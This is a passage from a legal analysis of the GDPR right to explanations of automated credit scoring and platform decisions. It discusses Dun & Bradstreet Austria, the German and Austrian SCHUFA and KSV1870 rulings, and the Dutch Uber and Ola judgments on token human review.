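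The authority's reading fits the text best. "Could" leaves the decision to the national court, which rules out a duty, and "inter alia" marks the method as one example. The Court also said only that such information may be sufficiently *transparent and intelligible*, which are the standards of form in requirement 4, and not that it would be complete. A controller that relies on a counterfactual must still meet requirement 2, for instance, and a counterfactual mentions only the data that it changes.

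The invented credit model from the first section shows the difference. The agency could truthfully tell the applicant that without her one default, her score would have been 0.92 instead of 0.71. She would learn how much the default mattered, but not that the agency had also used her income and her years at the address. Adding a list of the data used would easily fix this.

The choice of counterfactual is harder to fix. The agency could just as truthfully tell her that with an income of 3,000 euros instead of 2,000 her score would have been 0.80. Suppose the default is a mistake and the unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name. The statement about the default would lead her to the error, while the statement about income would lead her to look for a better-paid job. Both describe the model correctly, and the agency decides which one she sees. Langenbucher and Bauer object that, because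 only the scoring company has the model, it can pick the examples that show its decisions in the best light, and neither the consumer nor an outside observer can easily tell. They want a neutral body with access to the model to produce the explanations.

The Court's purpose test gives another reason for caution about counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision, and distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to do better next time. They argue that counterfactuals serve recourse well but are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation, and they propose letting people test a limited number of their own what-if questions on the model. The GDPR already helps with wrong data, since the applicant can ask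 for her file and find the default there, but an error in the computation would not show up in the file. Under paragraph 55, the information has to let her contest the decision, so a national court should ask whether the counterfactual she received could have done so.

The result in CK's case was a credit profile, so an agency explaining what would have led to "a different result" has to show how the profile would have changed. Langenbucher and Bauer give the example of a consumer who wonders whether she would have got her phone contract with one credit card fewer. Only someone who knows the operator's cut-off can answer that, and the operator's decision was not before the Court.

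### Can an explanation be both accurate and short?

Requirements 1 and 4 are in tension. The full procedure that a controller "actually applied" may involve hundreds of features and a formula that fills pages, and under requirement 5 the most exact accounts of that procedure are not enough on their own. The explanation must therefore select from the procedure or simplify it.

The German text, which is the original because German was the language of the case, has a slightly different emphasis. The passages that the Datenschutzbehörde quotes require the controller to explain the procedure *konkret angewandt* (applied in the concrete case), in a form that is *präzise* (precise), where the English version has "concise". In German, paragraph 59 therefore means that a mathematical formula is not precise enough, which is odd because formulas are precise. If the Court's approach to "meaningful" also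 applies here, the two versions complement each other, and the explanation must be both concise and precise.

An explanation of the invented three-feature model can easily be both brief and accurate. The agency can name the three features, give the effect of each on the applicant's score and stop there, and everything it has told her is true of the model. On this reading, a controller may leave out most of what is true to keep the explanation brief, but requirement 1 still limits it to statements that hold for the model it used.

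Explaining a decision is harder when no short statement is both true and informative. If the same model counted a default heavily only against people who had lived at their address for less than three years, "Your default lowered your score" would be correct for the applicant, who has lived at hers for two. But it would mislead her, because the default would hardly have mattered if she had lived there a year longer. The agency could tell her this, but if a few hundred features interacted in this way, it could not list every interaction, and the Court did not say which omissions make an explanation wrong.

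Some explanation software avoids the problem by building a second, simpler model that imitates the real one around a particular case, and explaining that one instead. Górski notes that explanations made for developers are not always faithful, meaning that they do not always match how the original model reached its output. Under requirement 1 this is a legal defect as well as a technical one. CK's case was about a tidy explanation that apparently belonged to a different calculation, and an imitation that departed from the real model when applied to her would have the same fault.

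Langenbucher and Bauer write that mathematical methods can condense a complicated model into something that consumers, or at least experts, can follow, but that an outsider needs the formula to apply them. They argue that the Court ruled out this option by considering only what the consumer herself can understand, and so overlooked the experts who could have audited the model for her or helped her to sue. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, likewise argues in its abstract that without in-depth technical information, people are less able to assess these systems independently.

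The criticism is fair about what CK can demand for herself, but it somewhat overstates what the Court decided. The Court held that a bare formula does not explain anything to a lay person. It did not hold that she may never receive one alongside a proper explanation, and an applicant with an expert could argue that the formula is relevant information for her. The company's trade secrets would then be an obstacle.

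The Court made no exception for controllers that cannot describe their models both briefly and truthfully. They must still provide the explanation under requirement 6, so their safest course is to choose a model they can explain. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, though mostly because their staff find them easier to work with.

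## What may stay secret, and who checks that the explanation is true?

Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell CK more because it regarded its scoring algorithm as a trade secret. Austrian law supported the refusal. Austria's Supreme Court and most legal writers treated such algorithms as trade secrets, as Richard de la Tour noted in his Opinion. Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian data protection law excluded access under Article 15 "as a rule" wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR allows this, and the Court of Justice answered in paragraphs 67 to 76 of its judgment.

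Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a scoring model can easily meet these conditions. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information". Article 23 requires any legal restriction of that right to be necessary and proportionate.

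The Court concluded that neither interest automatically overrides the other. A controller can still claim that the information it owes includes a trade secret or other people's personal data, but it must then give that information to the regulator or the court. The regulator or court, rather than the controller, weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives (paragraph 76).

Paragraph 4(6) failed because it fixed the result in advance, even though the words "as a rule" seem to leave room for exceptions. The Court had already held in *SCHUFA* that a member state cannot fix the result where EU law requires a case-by-case balance (paragraph 75). Austrian authorities must now disregard the provision. The Datenschutzbehörde told credit agencies in a circular that it would expect to see any secret they relied on, and that it could fine agencies that did not cooperate.

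### A rule from a building dispute

The Court took this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023), a Swedish case about a builder's bill. Norra Stockholm Bygg had built an office building for Nycander, which disputed the number of hours worked. The workers had recorded their presence in an electronic register, and Nycander asked for it as evidence. The builder objected that the register held its workers' personal data and existed only for tax inspections. Two courts ordered the company that ran the register to produce it unredacted. Sweden's Supreme Court then asked the Court whether a judge must consider the workers' interests.

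The Court of Justice said yes, because the right to a fair trial requires that the parties have access to the evidence they need to prove their case, even if it contains other people's data. But the judge must first ask whether something less intrusive would do, such as hearing a few witnesses. If not, the judge must consider protective measures, such as replacing names with codes, limiting public access to the file or forbidding the parties to use the data for anything else. To weigh this, the judge may ask to see the data first and then pass all or part of it to the other side (paragraph 58).

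In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court said that this case law applies fully to explanations of automated decisions (paragraph 74), but it also extended the case law. The Swedish ruling was about personal data in a civil trial, whereas the new rule also covers trade secrets and involves regulators. The new rule also requires a controller that claims secrecy to hand over the material, while the Swedish judge may ask to see the data but doesn't have to.

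### Who sees what

The Court did not set out the procedure step by step, but the GDPR and the Swedish ruling supply most of it:

1. The person asks for an explanation. The controller explains what it can and claims secrecy for the rest. In Austria the person must first show that a concrete automated decision affected her, according to the country's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026).
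2. The controller gives the disputed material to the regulator or court. The Court did not say whether it must do so as soon as it refuses the person or only after she complains or sues. The later moment is more practical, since until then nobody has asked for a ruling.
3. The regulator or judge examines whether the material is secret and whether the person needs it. A regulator can demand all the information necessary for its work (Article 58 of the GDPR), and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy (Article 54).
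4. The regulator or judge decides what to pass on, which should be no more than the person needs to use her rights effectively.

Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts, because he thought that controllers need not disclose their algorithms (point 80). A later Austrian case supports him. An energy supplier welcomed a man as a new customer and rejected him within the same minute because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The agency argued that its calculation method was a trade secret and that he was entitled only to the principle behind it. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that the agency had told him, among other things, that a variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his rating. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable, and gave the agency four weeks to explain which of his data it had used, which mathematical and statistical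 principles it had applied, and how each input had influenced the result.

The authority did not weigh the secrecy claim, and it does not mention receiving a formula from the agency. It could tell without one that the explanation was empty. But an order to explain the influence of each input comes close to requiring the weights, so the secrecy dispute could return once the agency has to comply. The agency could also appeal.

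If a person does need secret material, Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive offers a model for handling it. A court can:

- restrict documents to a limited number of people
- restrict hearings, and the transcripts of them, in the same way
- publish its decision with the secret passages removed

People who see a secret that the court has identified as confidential may not use or disclose it, even after the case ends, unless a court finds that it was not a trade secret or it becomes generally known. If a court limits who may see the secret, it must still allow access to at least one individual from each party and to the parties' lawyers.

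Article 9 covers lawsuits over stolen or misused secrets, so it does not directly govern disputes about access under the GDPR. The Court of Justice quoted it among the relevant laws but did not use it in its answer. A judge who wants to apply such measures in a case like CK's needs to find a basis in national procedural law or rely on the similar measures in the Swedish ruling.

### How could CK tell whether the explanation was true?

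To let CK check the company's account, the Vienna court's expert wanted her to have a list of at least 25 comparable cases from around the time of her own score. She could put each person's data through the formula and see whether it gave the recorded score. For a simple model, a list good enough for this check can also reveal the formula, even if the company withholds it. In the invented model from the first section, suppose two people on the list have the same income and years at their address, but one has a default and the other has none. Their scores are 0.71 and 0.92. Reversing the logistic function with ln(p / (1 − p)) gives about 0.9 and 2.4. The difference, 1.5, is the weight of a default. Four sufficiently different cases would yield all three weights and the constant, and the other 21 would show whether the same formula fits them all. The list would reveal much less about a model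 with hundreds of interacting features.

The list would also expose the other 25 people. Richard de la Tour described data about creditworthiness as sensitive information about a person's private life (point 70). Replacing the names with codes would not solve this, because under the Swedish ruling coded data remains personal data if someone could link it back to a person. Removing the dates of birth and addresses would make the data harder to link, but CK could not run the formula without them.

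The Court of Justice did not give CK the list. She has the right to see her own data and the profile behind the refusal, and to have any difference from the good score explained (paragraphs 63 to 65). These rights would expose a mismatch like the one in her case, but they are less useful against a false explanation that fits the score, such as one that leaves out a feature.

Richard de la Tour would have closed this gap by requiring that the person be able to verify the explanation, but the Court left that requirement out of its answer without explaining why. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority that receives the secret material should check that the explanation is accurate, and what rights the person has while only the authority can see the material. The Court said only that the authority must weigh the interests to decide how much access the person gets.

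The controller must explain the procedure it "actually applied", so a regulator that receives a complaint that the explanation is false has to find out what that procedure was.

### What an expert with the model can test

A court's expert or a regulator can check whether the explanation is true without revealing any secrets to the person, if the controller gives them access to the model. Suppose the agency has told the applicant in the invented example, who scored 0.71, that it uses only defaults, years at the address and income, and that her default lowered her score.

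The expert first runs the model on her data. If the result is not 0.71, the agency has supplied the wrong model or the wrong data. The expert can also ask the lender for its record of the score it received at the time, which the agency does not control.

Next, the expert removes the default from her data. The score rises to 0.92, so the agency's stated reason holds. If the expert changes only her postcode, the score should stay at 0.71. If it moves, the agency left a feature out of its explanation. Some features matter only in combination, so the expert should also change several at once.

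Finally, the expert can run the model on other people's records from the same months and compare the results with the scores the agency sent out. The Vienna expert had this check in mind, and it also guards against an agency handing over a model it never used. CK would learn whether the scores matched, but nothing about the other people.

All this is possible only if the agency has kept the model and the data as they were on the day of the decision. In the KSV1870 case, the agency checked the man's score by hand after he complained and replaced it with a better one. He put the original score at 403, and the authority inferred from the supplier's letter that the supplier automatically rejected applicants at 400 or above. With a margin that small, a minor update to the model or the data could change the outcome, and rerunning the model on later data would do little to explain the original refusal.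 The Court of Justice did not say whether controllers must keep old versions.

The authority's decision on KSV1870 ordered a better explanation but did not mention a rerun or say who would check the explanation. Enforcement of CK's 2019 judgment had stalled over the same question of who would check.

### Can the person argue about evidence she has not seen?

The Vienna court recognised that if only the judge sees the secret material, as it proposed, the person loses the detailed information she needs to check the explanation and contest the decision, which could make her right of access worthless (point 22 of the Opinion). The Swedish ruling supports this concern because it relies on each side's right to present its case on equal terms. A judge may also miss errors the person would notice at once, such as the model using an address she left years ago.

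Firms and third parties still have a good case against full disclosure. Anyone an agency has scored can make an Article 15 request, including a competitor's employee, and a formula cannot become secret again once it is public. The other people on a comparison list never agreed to let CK see their credit records. Intellectual property advisers accept the compromise. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes secrecy as something to protect through procedure rather than by denying the right of access, and it predicts that regulators and courts will use summaries, redactions and anonymisation.

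A summary does not help much if the dispute is about whether it is true. The measures in Article 9 would help more, because they guarantee that someone from each side sees the evidence. The Directive gives this guarantee to a company on trial for stealing a formula, but not to CK, who wants to know why a formula counted against her. A reason for the difference is that the alleged thief, unlike CK, often knows the secret already. But CK's lawyer, or an expert she chooses, could see the formula under a duty of confidentiality at little risk to the company.

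Where a court will not allow even that, it can adopt Huang and Grote's idea of letting the person ask the model a limited number of what-if questions. She can see her own data, so she can ask the court's expert to correct the old address or delete the disputed default and report the new score. The agency's weights would stay secret as long as the limit was too low for her to work them out from the answers. She could use the results in her argument, but she would still depend on the expert to notice a fault she had not thought to test for.

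## How have German and Austrian courts applied this to credit scores?

In January 2014, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, ruled on how much the credit agency SCHUFA had to reveal about its scores. A woman had sued to find out how SCHUFA calculated hers, after it passed on wrong information about her and her car finance fell through. The court held that she could learn which of her stored data SCHUFA had used, but not how it had weighed them. For about a decade, the judgment meant that SCHUFA didn't have to answer most questions about its method.

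The Karlsruhe court was applying German law from before the GDPR, but SCHUFA's practice continued after that law was replaced. According to Blasek's (2025) slides for a German conference, people who asked received a lot of general information, a rough description of the method (such as the words "logistic regression") and their scores. They did not learn which facts about them counted, or how much, in a calculation with more than 250 possible criteria.

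Five weeks after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a regional court in Munich, LG München II (2025), still held that a controller could rely on trade secrecy to withhold its scoring algorithm. The court also considered that the claimant had no right to the logic in any case, because there had been no automated decision.

### The end of OQ's case

A person who wants an explanation from SCHUFA can complain to a data protection authority and challenge the authority's decision in an administrative court, as OQ did, or sue SCHUFA in the civil courts. The administrative route was slow but produced the more detailed answer.

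The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden decided OQ's case in late 2025, seven years after she complained. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* adds details missing from the Luxembourg judgment. OQ had asked TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros through its EasyCredit service. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk" on the scorecard SCHUFA had built only for EasyCredit. OQ had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage obligations.

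The court held that SCHUFA must tell her:

- which categories of her data it actually used, and whether her neighbourhood played a part
- why those categories help to predict whether someone will pay
- how the factors rank by influence on her score, starting with the strongest
- how changes to individual data would alter the score
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may still keep its formulas, the exact coefficients, the interactions between factors and the make-up of its comparison groups.

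The Wiesbaden court required more than the Court of Justice, which had mentioned information about the effect of changed data only as an option. The Wiesbaden court made it one of several duties. It also added a duty to say why a category predicts payment, which gives OQ some of the justification that Górski called for.

The last item on the list may be the hardest to satisfy. SCHUFA had told OQ that EasyCredit borrowers default more often than others, and the court found that this did not explain her own rating. But the higher default rate could account for much of that rating. Suppose the agency in the invented example refits its model for a lender with riskier customers, and only the constant changes, from 1 to 0. An applicant with no defaults, two years at her address and an income of 2,000 euros drops from 0.92 to 0.80. Nothing in her file caused the drop, so a ranking of her data would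 not reveal it, and an explanation would also have to cover the lender's other customers.

The Wiesbaden judges also considered how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. TeamBank said it requested the score for every application but treated it as one of many factors, alongside income and existing debts. The court thought this was enough, since a bank orders a special scorecard because the standard one does not predict well enough for its customers. The reliance it required is closer to "draws strongly" than to refusal "in almost all cases".

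According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that summarised the court's press release, the data protection commissioner of Hesse must now act against SCHUFA but may choose the means. The commissioner supervises SCHUFA because the company has its seat in Wiesbaden, in Hesse. The court allowed an appeal.

### The civil courts disagree about proof

Lawsuits against SCHUFA itself have mostly concerned a preliminary question, whether a score amounted to a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split between the courts of first instance and the higher regional courts, which hear appeals.

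| Court | What persuaded it, or what it missed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leipzig, regional court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough | Ban on calculating and passing on the claimant's score by automated means |
| Bamberg, regional court, March 2025 | Letters from banks, and the fact that firms pay for the score | Similar ban, and 1,000 euros in damages |
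| Bayreuth, regional court, April 2025 | Specific loan refusals, and a presumption that SCHUFA failed to rebut | 3,000 euros in damages |
| Munich, higher regional court, February 2025 | No concrete evidence that the score had determined a particular decision | Claimant lost |
| Nuremberg, higher regional court, June 2025 | The same | Claimant lost |

The Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's score was decisive and left SCHUFA to show otherwise. It reasoned that in mass lending, firms pay for the scores and process applications by machine, so a bad score would almost always lead to a refusal, except perhaps for large loans. The court also set the most demanding requirements for what an explanation must contain. According to the headnotes of LG Bayreuth (2025), SCHUFA has to explain which data it used and how much weight each item had, and it cannot withhold this on grounds of secrecy.

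The appeal courts answered that the Court of Justice had set no general presumption and had left the score's role to be established case by case. They added that German consumer credit law also obliges lenders to look at income, assets and collateral. In July 2025 another panel in Munich, OLG München (2025), again required a specific decision based on the score and saw no basis for a general ban on scoring.

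The argument from consumer credit law is limited because it shows only what a lender must examine, which may differ from what decides the outcome. A lender can collect payslips from every applicant and still reject nearly everyone whose score is below its cut-off. PayTechLaw also notes that lawyers disagree about how strictly these rules bind lenders on very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases, where automation is most common.

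German procedure sometimes requires the better-informed party to say what happened, even if the other side bears the burden of proof. The Nuremberg court held that SCHUFA had no such duty because it knows as little as the applicant about how its customers decide. The applicant therefore had to prove something only the lender could see. The court also considered a refusal significant only if the contract matters for the person's way of life and she cannot get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. CK could probably have bought a prepaid phone card, so her case might have failed in Nuremberg.

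In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accused the German civil courts of finding new arguments for their old position on credit scoring instead of rethinking it after the Luxembourg rulings. Her title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", plays on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure may not make it practically impossible to exercise a right that EU law grants. She published the paper on 29 September 2026, three weeks before the Federal Court of Justice gave judgment.

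### The four judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Karlsruhe court decided appeals in four cases brought against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four, but the court's reasons contain much that its critics had asked for. Reporters disagreed about who had won. Nicolas (2026) wrote in the headline of *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the court had sided with the data collectors. Two days later, when the written reasons were available, Rijo (2026) published *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

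Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with the data SCHUFA held and a table of every score it had sent to customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the date, the name of the scorecard, the value, a rating level, the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data. There were up to six types: general data such as date of birth and sex, past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, credit use, length of credit history and sometimes the address. The letter also stated a "base score".

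*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of one of these men. His letter, dated 4 October 2023, gave him a base score of 20.22%. For enquiries by the same bank, his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA did not explain why, so he could not tell whether his data had changed between enquiries or SCHUFA had used different scorecards.

The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his claim for an explanation. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA on 7 October 2025 to disclose more, including weights. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the four Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA, and the Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

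SCHUFA won because the duty to explain arises only when a score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract. Dresden has to examine that for each score separately, so the man with the table of percentages may get an explanation for some rows and none for others. The court also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague and allowed them to redraft those parts.

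#### A refusal soon after a score

The court made it much easier for claimants to prove their case. According to Rijo, it named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from them. A claimant still has to show that a score led to a refusal, but at first she only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a firm and that the firm decided against her soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

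SCHUFA's letters provide half of this evidence, because the table gives the date of each score. The claimant provides the other half, which is the refusal and its date. It helps to ask SCHUFA early, since the 2023 letters went back only twelve months.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the rule of lightning and thunder and considers the burden of proof reversed. Nicolas describes a milder effect, in which the burden stays with the claimant in principle and the presumption helps her meet it. Much will depend on what SCHUFA must do to rebut the presumption. It could presumably show that the applicant's income was too low for the loan, but it would need the lender's file to do so. The Nuremberg court had treated SCHUFA's ignorance of its customers' decisions as a reason to spare it. Under the new rule, that ignorance counts against SCHUFA, which at least has contracts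 with these firms and can ask them.

The presumption also answers some of Janal's complaint, because a refused applicant no longer has to prove what happened inside the bank.

#### What SCHUFA must then explain

If a score was decisive, the 2023 letters are not enough. SCHUFA has to explain how it arrived at the rating for each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. A letter might show a good rating for payment defaults and a poor one for recent credit activity, leaving the reader to guess what made the second one poor and whether it outweighed the first.

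Dun & Bradstreet had given CK only the weights, while SCHUFA gave its claimants only their ratings. A person needs both to work out why they received their total score, and the Karlsruhe court requires both.

It comes close to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's position on weights, at least for the relation between types of data. The Court of Justice of the EU had not adopted that position.

The Dresden court will decide how much detail this takes. It could order percentages for the six types, or follow the Wiesbaden court and require only a ranking. The difference matters to anyone who wants to contest a score. In the invented example, the applicant would learn from a ranking that her default hurt her score most, but not that it outweighed her income and her two years at her address combined (1.5 against 1.4).

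The court also rejected SCHUFA's general argument that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA could presumably still make a more specific claim, for instance about its comparison groups, but it would have to show the material to the Dresden judges. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the weights themselves counted as a trade secret.

#### The base score

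Many Germans know only their base score, a percentage that SCHUFA calculates solely for the consumer's own information. The Karlsruhe court doubted whether the right to an explanation covers this score, because no bank or shop can have based a refusal on it.

According to LG Bayreuth, however, SCHUFA calculated a base score and then adjusted it up or down for the customer's industry and the planned transaction. Blasek's example, with a base score of 99.62% and scores of 9,955 for banks and 9,988 for mail order, fits that description. If the scores that lenders receive start from the base score, the base score is a step in the procedure that SCHUFA "actually applied", and explaining a lender's score would mean explaining the base score too. If SCHUFA calculates the two separately, the doubt is justified. The Dresden judges could settle this by finding out how SCHUFA calculates the scores.

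### Austria requires a concrete decision

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, adopted the "draws strongly" test two weeks after *SCHUFA*. It then had to decide whether a person can demand to know the logic behind a score when nobody knows what the credit agency's customer did with it.

The case it decided on 11 June 2026 began with a man who asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. The agency did not explain its scoring, and in January 2022 the data protection authority found that it should have. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025. It found that a mail-order company had looked up his score on 14 April 2019, that such companies check whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and that a low score can lead to an automatic refusal. It therefore concluded that the score was a decisive factor.

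The agency appealed, asking whether the right requires a concrete decision or whether it is enough that the agency might have contributed to one "irgendwie, irgendwo, irgendwann" (somehow, somewhere, some time).

The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the judgment. In December 2025 it had already held that the mere possibility of an effect is not enough, and it now called its case law settled. The court reads Article 15(1)(h) as giving a person the right to information about a score that underlay a concrete decision. The lower court had described how mail-order companies generally behave but had made no findings about what this company decided in this man's case. Without such findings, no one could judge whether the score had strongly influenced the decision or whether the decision had significantly affected him.

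The German presumption would not have helped him, because it links a score to a refusal and he could prove only a look-up. The energy customer in the KSV1870 case has a stronger case, because the supplier rejected him within the same minute.

CK would also pass the Austrian test, since the phone operator refused her. It is unclear whether the Administrative Court of Vienna has since written the order that would enforce her 2019 judgment. The October judgments from Karlsruhe do not bind that court, but a duty to explain each rating and how the ratings are weighted against each other would give it workable wording for the order and would cover part of its own expert's list.

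### Must someone be refused before she can ask?

German and Austrian judges now agree that a person who only wants to know how an agency rates her has no right to the logic behind the score. Hubrig thinks this is a serious mistake. She argues that the right of access was meant to serve informational self-determination, the German constitutional idea that people should control what others know about them and do with that knowledge. In her view, the Karlsruhe court has reduced it to a way of limiting damage after a person has lost a loan or a flat. She thinks citizens should be able to question such systems before that happens.

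The courts link the duty to explain in Article 15(1)(h) to Article 22. A score that nobody acted on doesn't trigger the duty because it has no legal or similarly significant effect. The explanation is also meant to help a person contest a decision, which they can't do if no decision was made.

Hubrig has a better argument from the wording than from the purpose. Articles 13 and 14 share the phrase "the existence of automated decision-making" with Article 15, but they apply before the controller can have decided anything, so there the phrase cannot mean a decision already taken. The Court of Justice has said that the three provisions form a whole. Under Recital 63, access should let people verify that the processing is lawful, which they may want to do at any time.

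Both sides could be partly right. An agency whose scores regularly decide contracts could owe everyone a general account of its method, including the types of data it uses and their usual weight, and also owe a refused applicant an explanation of her own result. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage could then see from the general account that three credit card applications in a month might hurt her chances. Only the individual explanation would require a concrete decision, which is where that condition makes most sense.

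Under the stricter reading, the person scored can still obtain the data an agency holds about her and have mistakes corrected. In Austria and Germany, though, she will not learn how much a correct entry harms her unless the agency chooses to tell her or a lender first refuses her.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has chosen to explain credit scores to the people it rates. It announced a new score in April 2025 and has been gradually introducing it since spring 2026. The change affects almost every adult in Germany, since the agency holds data on about 68 million people.

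The new score uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and the points add up to the score. The consumer finance publication Biallo (2026) reports a scale of 100 to 999. According to SCHUFA, age, sex, origin and name are not criteria. The old data types included date of birth and sex. PPC Land reports that people should be able to calculate their own score from published criteria and point values.

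The invented model shows why such a score is easy to explain. If we leave out the last step, the logistic function, and multiply z by 100, every applicant starts with 100 points, loses 150 for each default, gains 20 for each year at her address and gains 50 for each 1,000 euros of monthly income. The applicant with one default has 100 − 150 + 40 + 100 = 90 points. Without the default she would have 240. The lender's cut-off of 0.80 becomes 139 points, so she is 49 short, and she can see that either clearing the default or earning another 1,000 euros a month would bring her above the cut-off.

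This model needs no separate explanation method because its calculation is itself the explanation, which is short and faithful by construction. The table of points also gives the value of each factor and the ranges of data that receive it, which the Vienna expert had wanted for CK. An applicant could add up the points and detect a false explanation without going to court.

The Wiesbaden court used the announcement against SCHUFA. It saw no legitimate interest in hiding the reasons for an old score when SCHUFA had promised full transparency for the next one. The court was asking for reasons and a ranking, which reveal much less than a formula. That weakens an objection SCHUFA might reasonably have raised, that an old formula can stay valuable while lenders still use it.

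Critics question how transparent SCHUFA's new score is. In June 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, a paper on complaints about how transparent and understandable the score is. In a parliamentary question that the Justice Ministry answered on 19 May (Bundestag 2026), the questioners objected that people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow. Hubrig doubts that the twelve criteria are as transparent as SCHUFA's publicity suggests.

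A published table of points shows that a recent credit application lowers the score, but not why SCHUFA thinks it should. The Wiesbaden court demanded that justification for OQ's old score. The table also omits the lender's cut-off, and it explains a refusal only if the lender used this score. During the changeover, some lenders may still receive older scores, and a bank that finds twelve criteria too coarse can feed the new score into a larger model of its own. The table would then fully explain only one input to that model, and the applicant would have to ask the bank about the rest.

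The October judgments will matter for such cases and for refusals based on the old scores. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has also had to comply with a new German scoring statute, which has its own rules on what an agency may use and must disclose.

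## What have Dutch courts and the Dutch regulator required of Uber and Ola?

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the ride-hailing company Uber's argument that its employees took the decision to close drivers' accounts. Uber could not argue, as a credit agency can, that somebody else takes the decision, because it collects the data on its drivers, runs the software that looks for fraud among them and closes their accounts. The same day the court decided a second case against Uber and one against its competitor Ola, about what the companies must tell drivers about their algorithms.

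All but one of the drivers belonged to a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU); the other worked in Portugal. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and relied on Article 15(1)(h), as CK did in Vienna. Unlike CK, they also wanted to prove that they were employees, and they thought that showing how closely algorithms controlled their work would help (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

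### Which processes counted as decisions

The three judgments covered most of what the companies' software does to a driver:

- Uber's deactivation of accounts for suspected fraud
- Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, its calculation of fares and its average ratings of drivers
- Ola's "fraud probability score", its earnings profile of each driver and its allocation of rides

In March 2021 the district court found that the matching, the earnings profile and the allocation of rides did not significantly affect drivers, so the companies did not have to explain them. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It treated ride assignment, prices, ratings, fraud scores and deactivation as automated decisions, according to a statement from the drivers' side in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), an academic note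 on the judgments by Metikoš (2023), reports that the court granted most of the requests but turned one driver down.

Deactivation clearly has a significant effect on a driver, because it ends his income from the app. Losing one ride to a colleague costs him a few euros, less than CK's phone contract was worth. A court that looked only at single rides would therefore never find a significant effect, even though the same rules apply to every ride and largely determine what he earns over a month.

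The Court of Appeal held that Article 15(1)(h) requires companies to explain only decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. The court acknowledged that the Dutch text of the GDPR could also include partly automated decisions, but it preferred the English and French versions. Metikoš answers that those versions are just as ambiguous, because "at least in those cases" can refer to automated decision-making in general. He calls the judgments only a partial victory because of the limit to Article 22 decisions. He hoped that a broader Austrian reading would prevail, citing a 2020 order by Austria's data protection authority to explain a decision that was not fully automated. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since taken a narrower view, at least for credit scores, by requiring a concrete decision based on the score.

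### Two reviewers in Krakow

On the narrow reading, Uber had to explain a driver's deactivation only if no person had really made the decision. Uber's software flagged behaviour that might be fraud. Two employees of its risk team then examined the account under internal protocols, and the driver lost access only if both agreed, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The district court had accepted this as a human decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

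The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, describing the reviews as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). A barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer wrote the chambers' note, but the EU agency Eurofound gives the same account in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the risk team worked in Krakow and had no personal contact with the drivers, and Uber did not show that its review was more than token.

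The court applied a standard from the European data protection authorities' guidelines, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Two employees signing off on a decision does not show that they had either. Reviewers who see only the software's flag and a protocol for interpreting it will agree with each other and with the software nearly every time. Nobody asked the driver, who might have explained that his passengers kept failing to turn up.

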